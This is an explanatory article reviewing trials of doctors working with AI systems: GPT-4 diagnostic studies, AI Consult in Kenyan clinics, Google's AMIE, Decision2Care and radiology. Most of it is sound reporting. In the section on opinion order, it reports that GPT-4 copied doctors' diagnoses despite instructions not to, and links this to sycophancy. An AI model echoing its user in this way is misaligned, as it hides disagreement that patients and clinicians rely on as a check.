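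This time GPT-4 helped, raising doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time, since reading another plan gives a doctor a reason to reconsider her own. The review cautions against concluding that GPT-4 is better at management than at diagnosis, because the tasks, information and scoring all differed between the two trials. Doctors with GPT-4 still did not automatically outscore GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

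### Who gives the first opinion

The doctors in the 2023 trial had to work out for themselves how to use a chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to follow a set routine. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis, and invited the doctor to discuss the case.

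Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested two versions of the routine on 70 US doctors. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and could read GPT-4's analysis before writing their own. In the doctor-first group, 43 doctors answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answers. After reading the model's analysis and the comparison, they kept or revised their answers. The researchers used the same cases and marking scheme as Goh and colleagues' trial.

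Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when GPT-4 gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its summary. Each of these two figures comes from at most 30 answers, and the researchers found no significant difference between the model and the doctors who used it.

The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's answers before they saw GPT-4's, because no separate group worked without AI throughout. The AI-first result therefore compares randomly assigned groups of doctors, and its advantage of 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) is fairly good evidence that the system helped. The doctor-first gain of 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) compares the same doctors before and after they saw GPT-4's answers, so some of it could come from looking at the case twice, which a doctor can do without AI.

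The order made no clear difference to the total score. The AI-first group's lead of 3 points could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap much below about 10 points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9% better (1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. In the doctor-first group, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctor read GPT-4's analysis.

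The order also changed what GPT-4 wrote, although it had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers when making its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in the doctor-first group, where the model had received her answers, and 3% of the time in the AI-first group. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

A second opinion loses much of its value as a check if it repeats the first. Everett and colleagues connect the overlap with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may develop because people rate agreeable answers more highly during training. But if the AI goes first, the doctor may anchor on its answer before she has thought about the patient. A hospital might avoid both problems by running the model on the record without the doctor's answers and withholding its analysis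 until she has written hers, but the trial did not test this.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to the designed routine, because GPT-4's solo score had hardly changed. The design probably helped, but the doctors were different and, a year later, more of them were used to chatbots. The routine sometimes failed. In 10% of doctor-first cases, the software left out the comparison of the two analyses. In one AI-first case, GPT-4 reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold, and the doctor corrected it.

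### When the advice is wrong

That doctor could catch the mistake by looking at one number. An error in assessing a whole case is harder to find, because she may have to repeat most of the reasoning to see where it went wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors who had learned to be careful with AI would resist bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive suggestions that were either error-free or contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group chose to consult it.

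Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower, according to Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx*. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis they ranked first. If the flawed advice affected only the doctors who consulted it, it would have lowered their overall score by roughly 20 points.

Both groups had access to AI, although the newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure". The trial compared good advice with flawed advice and had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse for doctors than no advice. It does show that the training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT were not enough to protect doctors from flawed advice. How much harm this would cause in a hospital depends on how often the model makes such errors on its own, which the trial could not measure because its errors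 were planted.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made on its own. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites what it finds alongside its answer. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

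These results showed both automation neglect and automation bias. Doctors who were wrong when CORA was right did not adopt its answer about 36% of the time, and those who were right when CORA was wrong abandoned their correct answer about 35% of the time.

The sources reduced the neglect but worsened the bias. When doctors judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they accepted 77% of the corrections they needed, compared with 34% when they judged that none did. But they kept a correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and a wrong answer that seems to have a source behind it may also be more plausible. Even so, the result weakens the common assumption that doctors can use AI safely as long as they can see its evidence.

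*AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations accompanied them.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They hold a three-year diploma, see patients by themselves and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a social enterprise founded in Nairobi in 2012, runs a network of clinics that rely on them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda had already tried decision-tree software, which gave reminders for some common conditions, but its fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients' problems. Penda then turned to a language model. An early version produced some improvements, but Penda still needed a way to intervene at the right moments without overwhelming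 clinicians with alerts.

The resulting tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record, and the clinical officer does not have to prompt it. When she finishes a field and moves on, the software can send the notes, without details that identify the patient, to GPT-4o. Fixed instructions set the thresholds for minor and critical problems and direct the model towards Kenyan treatment guidelines. The tool shows green if the model found no problem, yellow if it found a minor one and red if it found a critical one. She can read the suggestions, copy parts into her notes, or disregard them.

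Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer examining an infant heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited AI Consult, a tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The tool could not listen to the child's chest, so the diagnosis still depended on the officer's examination.

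Penda first evaluated AI Consult in a quality-improvement study of about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it (Muriuki, 2025, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*). The study was not randomised, so some of that gap could reflect differences between the clinicians.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial of an updated version of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics. They assigned the 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without it, because officers would probably apply what they learned from the tool to patients they later saw without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

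The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used AI. The panel also assessed the notes from 2,000 visits.

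The trial reports its results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. A ratio below 1 is better for treatment failure, and a ratio above 1 is better for note quality and correct antibiotic use.

| Outcome with AI Consult, compared with usual care | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
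| Notes record an appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Notes record an appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Notes are comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

Treatment failed for slightly more patients in the AI group (102, or 2.2%) than in the other (94, or 2.0%), but after adjustment for the clinic and the individual officer, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the other group's. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

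Agweyu and colleagues give several reasons why better notes might not have led to clearly better outcomes. A patient's outcome over the next two weeks depends on much besides the consultation. Penda already audited its officers and gave them feedback, which left less to improve, and officers in the same clinic may have shared what they learned from the tool. Officers also did not have to follow the tool's advice. Two weeks may be too short for some benefits to appear, and a newer model might do better than GPT-4o.

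The red alerts suggest that unused advice was part of the reason. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision justified in only 28%. Many officers seem to have left sound advice unused, an example of automation neglect in a working clinic. Pressing them harder to follow the alerts could recover some of the lost benefit, but would also lead them to follow more of the unsafe or inappropriate advice.

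The trial's summary describes AI Consult as safe, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to it. The discussion section is more cautious because the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks, so it could hardly show whether officers became less able to manage without the tool. The researchers did not work for OpenAI, but two of them held stock options in Penda, which had received computing credits and technical advice from OpenAI.

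### Written cases, charts and patients

Written cases let researchers give every doctor the same patient and plant mistakes that would be unethical in a clinic. They are a good way to test whether a routine improves reasoning, which order of opinions works better and how doctors respond to errors. But they can't test a doctor's judgement as a whole, because somebody has already taken the history.

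Simulated consultations are closer to real practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. After adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). AI support during a live conversation may therefore help too, although a simulated patient's health does not depend on the doctor's decisions.

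Scores for medical notes from real visits measure what the clinician wrote. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions, but the strongest results were for diagnoses and plans recorded in the notes. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a better note could reflect better thinking or just better wording. The trial offers some evidence that the tool also changed what officers did. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, compared with $0.04 for running the model, but there was no clear change in how often officers used antibiotics correctly for fever. Comparing the tests and drugs patients received would be more informative than comparing notes again.

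Patient outcomes matter most to a clinic, but they are an insensitive measure of whether AI helps clinicians think, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer writes. The trial's planners hoped that AI would halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, they would have needed more than 30,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%. A later calculation put the number above 100,000 for modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Such a trial can therefore rule out a large effect on outcomes, as this one did, with far fewer patients than it would need to confirm a small one.

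*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should compare doctors who have AI with doctors who do not, rather than comparing AI with doctors. That was the comparison in Kenya, and it is the right one for a clinic deciding whether to install the tool. However, it does not test whether the clinician adds anything to the AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

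Throughout the trial, clinical officers remained fully responsible for their patients. An officer who overrides a red alert can read the advice she is rejecting, but a green signal means only that the model found no problem in the notes she typed. To check that, she would have to review the whole consultation herself. The safety review covered red alerts, so it could not measure how often a green signal appeared despite a mistake. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so Penda and the researchers had to judge whether officers could rely on it.

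## AI takes the history and drafts the plan, and a doctor signs off

In the trials of doctors using GPT-4 on written cases, a clinician had already met the patient and written up the case before the model received it. Google has tested the reverse, dividing the work by step so that AI interviews the patient and a doctor reads the write-up afterwards. This could save doctors a lot of time, because taking a history is slow, but the sign-off may be the only point at which a clinician considers the case.

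### How guardrailed AMIE works

AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations, built on its Gemini language models. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, which may not give a patient individual medical advice. Stutz and Harris (2025) explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the restriction exists because individual diagnoses and treatment plans are regulated activities, which licensed professionals must review and approve.

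If the breathless man used g-AMIE, he would type his answers into a chat window. The software would first ask about his symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it had a provisional list of diagnoses, it would ask questions to help tell them apart, such as whether his breathing gets worse when he lies flat, which suggests heart failure. Finally, it would show him a summary, ask him to correct any errors and tell him that a doctor would see the transcript.

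g-AMIE could not tell the patient that he might have heart failure, or advise him to stop taking ibuprofen. A second program checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites it if necessary. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

After the chat, g-AMIE writes a note in a standard medical format, with sections for what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees both beside the full transcript and can edit everything but the transcript. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can do this hours after the interview, so the patient can start without waiting for a doctor to be available.

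### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in text chats with actors playing patients from 60 scripted scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE as the interviewer, once with a primary care doctor who had about five years' experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (professionals who see patients themselves, often under a doctor's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers could not give advice and had to write the same kind of note. More experienced doctors then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and a separate group of doctors judged the results.

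| Measure | g-AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| "Red flag" questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The red flags were ten questions per scenario that could help rule serious illness in or out, though a good clinician would not normally ask all ten. Gemini-based software scored the diagnoses against the scripted answers, but the independent doctors also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses more highly.

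The comparison probably favours g-AMIE. Doctors rarely take a history by typing, and they learn to form a diagnosis while they talk, so forbidding them to share it may have disrupted their reasoning. None of the human interviewers had training in the format. Vedadi and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company, acknowledge that the study likely underestimates clinicians and warn against treating it as a measure of their performance in practice.

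Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than conducting a full text consultation. The figure for full consultations came from an earlier AMIE study, so this was not a randomised comparison. The saving over an ordinary spoken appointment could also be quite different.

Across all three groups, reviewers thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant edit. Among g-AMIE's sections, the plan needed one most often, in half of the cases. Reviewers added tests or more urgent care, shortened wordy passages and corrected invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. One g-AMIE note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, which made gallbladder inflammation look less likely.

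But the edits did not reliably improve the drafts. Judging by the independent doctors' ratings, editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. Some of the decline may be statistical, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Reviewers and raters may also have had in mind clinics with different tests available. A separate section covers the argument, based partly on results like these, that AI should work alone.

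### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments chatted with it up to five days before their visit. This version could suggest possible diagnoses for patients to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient in person or by video and could ask any question again.

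Another doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if a patient seemed distressed or at risk. The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer and good enough English to use the system. The result is therefore encouraging for fairly straightforward cases under close supervision, but it provides little evidence about unsupervised interviews with patients who need emergency care.

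For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, the researchers established a final diagnosis from the medical records eight weeks later. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included that diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Doctors who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the staff's plans as more practical and cost-effective. The staff had advantages, though, because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

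Clinicians returned 60 surveys about these visits. In 16, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. Research staff had to email the documents, which caused delays. In 75% of the other 44, the clinician found the preparation helpful. Those interviewed said visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. They could verify it with the patient, who was present, but a doctor who signs off g-AMIE's draft has only what is on the screen.

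Google has since begun a randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* presents the study as the step beyond testing feasibility.

### What the transcript leaves out

A doctor signing off can check the note against the transcript, but without seeing the patient she cannot tell whether his answers left something out. Suppose the software asks the breathless man whether he takes any regular medicines. He takes ibuprofen for his knee but doesn't think of it as a regular medicine, so he types "no". The note then records "no regular medicines", which matches the transcript. A doctor in the room might have seen him limp and asked what he was taking for it.

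She would also have heard whether he could finish a sentence without stopping for breath, and noticed if he hesitated over a question about alcohol. In Boston, AMIE had no access to the patient's tone of voice, a physical examination or the medical record. Real patients may also be less forthcoming than actors with a script. Google Research's *SymptomAI*, which describes a study of AI symptom interviews with 13,917 people, notes that everyday patients often give incomplete information.

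A doctor who does not take the history also cannot choose the next question, so the transcript may lack questions that her own suspicions would have prompted. On average, g-AMIE missed about a third of the red flags, and a reviewer can easily overlook a missing question because nothing in the transcript marks the gap. Some reviewing doctors told Vedadi and colleagues that they would always need to verify certain red flags and examination findings themselves. They also wanted more ways to follow up, such as calling the patient directly.

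Better recording could recover some of these cues. Google has tested, again with actors, a version of AMIE that interprets video and audio and guides patients through a virtual examination. It might detect the limp, but unless the doctor watches the recording, she still depends on the software to identify the limp as important and report it.

### How errors build up over five steps

Suppose a case passes through five steps: taking the history, summarising it, listing diagnoses, choosing tests and choosing treatment. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 patients, about 226 would have at least one error.

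If the doctor finds and corrects the errors in half of those faulty cases at sign-off, 113 faulty cases remain, and about 89% of patients have an error-free case. Alternatively, someone could check each step before the next one begins.

| Checking | Cases with all five steps right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 77.4% |
| One sign-off repairs half of the faulty cases | 88.7% |
| A check after each step repairs half of the errors | 88.1% |
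| A check after each step repairs four in five errors | 95.1% |

Checking each step separately helps only if people find more errors that way. They may well, since comparing a summary with a transcript is a much narrower task than judging a whole case. The main argument for dividing the work by step is that each stage produces something a person can inspect before an error spreads. However, five careful checks could easily use up the time the software saved.

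The calculation also assumes that the doctor never makes a good draft worse. If she repaired 113 faulty cases but introduced errors into 113 of the 774 sound ones, or about 15%, sign-off would leave the number of faulty cases unchanged. Editing lowered the rated quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 22% of scenarios. A lower rating does not necessarily mean a wrong diagnosis, but it is a reason to measure the harm from edits as well as the benefit.

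Real errors also aren't independent. If nobody learns about the ibuprofen, the summary, diagnosis and treatment may all be wrong together. In the extreme case, the same 5% of patients would have all the errors. Fewer patients would be affected, but their errors would be harder to catch because the parts of the draft would agree with each other.

### Decision2Care: a record of every choice

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to make each stage easier to inspect by building Decision2Care, an agent (software that chooses and carries out a series of actions) for emergency and intensive care. Other medical agents typically explain their decisions in text, which may leave out the findings that led to them. Decision2Care produces no text; at each stage, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as the possible diagnoses or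 the next tests. A separate controller then applies fixed rules. For example, it takes the most probable action, and it orders a particular blood test if the model gives at least a 50% probability that the test is needed. The agent cannot take an action that is not on the list.

The system records each question, the evidence available at that point, the probabilities and the rule applied. One patient had abdominal pain after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the model gave a 5% probability to a clot in the lung and 89% to gallbladder inflammation, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The probability of a clot rose to 45% after an abdominal scan and 96% after a chest scan. A reviewer can see from the record both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

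The doctor can also remove a result and run the case again. This takes seconds and gives better evidence of what the diagnosis depended on than a written explanation would. When the researchers left out two enzyme tests for pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points among the pancreatitis patients who had those tests. Removing any other source of evidence did not change those patients' diagnoses.

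The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software. It covered 546 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess, each involving one of 12 diseases. When the software requested a test, it received the result the hospital had recorded. Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of cases correctly in a median of 2.2 seconds. MIRA-v2, a language-model agent, scored between 86.1% and 91.7% depending on which language model it used, and took over 90 seconds. Without the written history, Decision2Care's accuracy fell to 59.4%, so much of its performance depended on history-taking, the step that AMIE takes over.

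Bao and colleagues also tested deferral, setting a confidence threshold at which the software would keep about half of the cases and pass the rest to a clinician. It diagnosed 265 of the 269 cases it kept correctly. The other 277 contained 67 of its 71 errors, so about three-quarters of the diagnoses sent for review were already correct. Reviewing such a queue could encourage automation bias.

The researchers traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report. In one case, the patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the software never ordered the enzyme tests. Adding the recorded enzyme result did not correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the software's confidence enough to send the case to a clinician. The record showed what the software had considered, but a reviewer would still have had to notice the missing tests, just as she would have to notice a question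 AMIE never asked.

Bao and colleagues present their findings as a reason to run prospective trials, and their results show why those trials are needed. The software got only 46% of pneumonia cases right, and there were only seven patients with bleeding around the brain. The researchers treated the hospital's recorded diagnosis as the correct answer even when it was debatable. In one of the four confident "errors", the software described bleeding that a scan had found the day after surgery, while the record gave the inflammation that had led to the operation. The researchers judged that 88% of the software's drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81% for the hospital's first-day care, but they scored treatment only where the diagnosis was right. They used records from a second hospital only to test predictions of death.

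The record is also too long for any doctor to check in full before approving a plan, because the model answered an average of 233 questions per case. It seems better suited to investigating a case that has gone wrong, or to checking a sample of cases each week.

### Is sign-off a judgement or a formality?

A hospital could start by measuring how often doctors edit the drafts, but that rate is hard to interpret on its own. A doctor who changes nothing may have read an excellent draft or may not have read it at all. A high edit rate is ambiguous too. Many edits to g-AMIE's notes only made them shorter, and the independent judges often disagreed with how reviewers had edited the message to the patient. The hospital would learn more by having other doctors judge a sample of cases before and after editing, as Vedadi and colleagues did.

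The time a doctor spends on each case can show that a sign-off was only a formality, but not that the doctor exercised judgement. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word transcript takes eight minutes to read, so a doctor who approves the case after one minute has not read it all. A doctor who takes ten minutes may have studied it closely or may have been interrupted. Hospitals should also record whether the doctor opened the transcript, because in more than a quarter of the Boston surveys the doctor reported having no chance to read it.

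Planting errors would be the most direct way to test the doctors' review. The hospital could mix drafts containing known errors with sound ones in a practice queue, then count how many errors the doctors caught and how many sound drafts they made worse. Vedadi and colleagues' study did not include such a test. The planted errors should include both contradictions between note and transcript and omissions from the interview, because a doctor may be good at catching the first and poor at the second. The test would also need enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If doctors caught 10 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, whereas if they caught 100 of 200, the range would be 43% to 57%.

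These results would also help decide who should be held responsible for a mistake. In g-AMIE's design, the reviewing doctor remains accountable for the final decision, though her legal duties are a separate matter. Holding her accountable is reasonable for the kinds of error that most doctors catch in such a test, but much less reasonable for omissions that hardly any of them notice.

If doctors approve too many faulty drafts, the hospital could have them write the plan themselves. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that sets out treatment options, the conditions for each and what to do if those conditions change. The 250 doctors in the study used it to write their own plans, which scored about 13 points higher out of 100 than plans written without help. The score measured how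 fully the plans covered requirements set by experts, and nobody used the plans to treat patients. Writing a plan forces a doctor to commit to a view of the case, but it takes longer than approving one, so the hospital would save less time.

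## Radiology: separate jobs for AI and radiologist

A doctor who signs off an AI's draft goes over work the AI has already done. In radiology, the usual plan for years was for the radiologist and the AI to examine the same image. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, think this overlap is often a mistake. In *Beyond Assistance*, a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they proposed giving the radiologist and the AI separate jobs.

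*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. The proposal starts from the premise that radiologists who read an image alongside AI do not know when to trust it, and so fall into both automation bias and automation neglect. In the AI-first model, AI does the first steps, such as preparing the patient's background from the health record, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist begins, and AI helps afterwards by writing the report or recommending follow-up. These two models divide the work by step, while the case allocation model divides it by case, so that AI handles some patients' images entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

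Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer case allocation. Under this approach, AI might rule out normal images, or a hospital might sort cases by risk or complexity.

### One chest X-ray in two orders

Suppose the breathless man from the emergency department has had a chest X-ray. In the AI-first model, software searches his record before anyone opens the image and writes a few lines of background: breathless for three days, pulse 104, swollen ankles, taking ibuprofen. The radiologist reads this and then looks at the X-ray, which has no AI marks on it. She sees a large heart and some fluid in the lungs, and reports probable heart failure. She has judged the image for herself, but the software selected what she knew about the patient. If it left out the swollen ankles, she could find that out only by searching the record,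 which the software was supposed to do for her.

In the doctor-first model, the radiologist opens the image and the referral and dictates what she sees. AI then condenses her findings into a conclusion, such as "probable heart failure, suggest ultrasound of the heart", which she corrects or approves. The conclusion is easier to check because she has just seen everything it should reflect. But AI has proposed both the diagnosis and the next test, and a busy radiologist may accept them without much thought.

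In both versions, the radiologist forms her own view of the image before any AI reading can influence her. But one of RSNA's examples, in which a trauma centre uses the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight, may not keep the two jobs separate. If the AI readings are waiting for the radiologist in the morning, she again has to decide how far to trust them, and the separation has achieved very little.

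### What 227 radiologists did with AI's predictions

The main evidence for the premise comes from an experiment that Rajpurkar helped to run. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image.

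For each possible finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of the radiologists (159) read different cases in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case, and 35 read 50 cases first without AI and then with it.

Few of these findings have a definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the image and the history, as the correct answer. Measured by closeness to this panel's opinion, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own gave an AUROC of 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

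The radiologists did not achieve that gain. AI predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average made no significant difference to their accuracy. They also took 4% longer with AI. Clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%. This was a small improvement of just under one percentage point, on a gap of about 22.

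On average, AI made little difference to radiologists' performance because its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. AI also helped in cases where they were unsure without it, and did harm where they were confident without it that nothing was there. These effects show that the radiologists were not simply ignoring the AI.

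### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues traced the losses to two errors. One is automation neglect, which they measured as giving the AI's prediction less weight than one's own judgement. The other is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it comes from the same image the radiologist read. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect.

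An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors combine. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows an airspace opacity, a cloudy area where something other than air fills part of the lung. A radiologist sees a faint patch and puts the chance of a real opacity at 50%. The AI then reports 30%. Should she raise her estimate or lower it?

Under Bayes' rule, the radiologist multiplies her starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the AI gives this figure when the opacity is real than when it is not. The AI's figure of 30% is high compared with the usual 10% across all patients. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, so its likelihood ratio is about 3.9. If treated as fresh evidence, the figure therefore supports her view that the opacity is real.

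But she has already counted the patch, so she needs to know what 30% means for X-rays with a patch like this one. Suppose the AI usually scores such patches much higher when they are real, and gives a figure near 30% to only 10% of the real ones but to 20% of the false ones. The correct ratio is then 10% to 20%, or 0.5. This halves her odds from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 2, so she should lower her estimate to 33%.

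Agarwal and colleagues modelled the radiologists' behaviour as log(new odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds). Someone who updates correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the ratio that allows for the overlap. The best-fitting version used the ratio that ignores the overlap, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. In this example *d* has no effect, because the logarithm of even odds is zero.

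| How she uses the AI's 30% | Her new estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 50% |
| Allows for the overlap and gives it full weight (correct) | 33% |
| Allows for the overlap but gives it a weight of 0.26 | 46% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives it a weight of 0.26, like the radiologists | 59% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives it full weight | 79% |

Automation neglect alone leaves her better off than she was without AI, since 46% is still a move in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap moves her in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this happened to the radiologists in 22.5% of assessments, where AI widened the gap from the panel's verdict by about 4 percentage points. In a quarter of assessments, the overlap did not mislead them, and AI narrowed the gap by 9.5 points. In the remaining half, they tended to move in the right direction but could go too far, and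 the gap widened by 3 points.

This radiologist gives the AI too little weight, but if she trusted it fully she would end up at 79%, further from the right answer than before. "Too much trust or too little" therefore does not quite describe the problem.

### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to calculate the best way to divide the cases. For each AI prediction, they compared the expected cost of errors from decisions by the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and AI costs nothing, and varied the cost of missing a finding.

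For airspace opacity, AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, but never more than about half, and in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case, and it saved $4.90 per patient. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the AI's prediction in many more cases.

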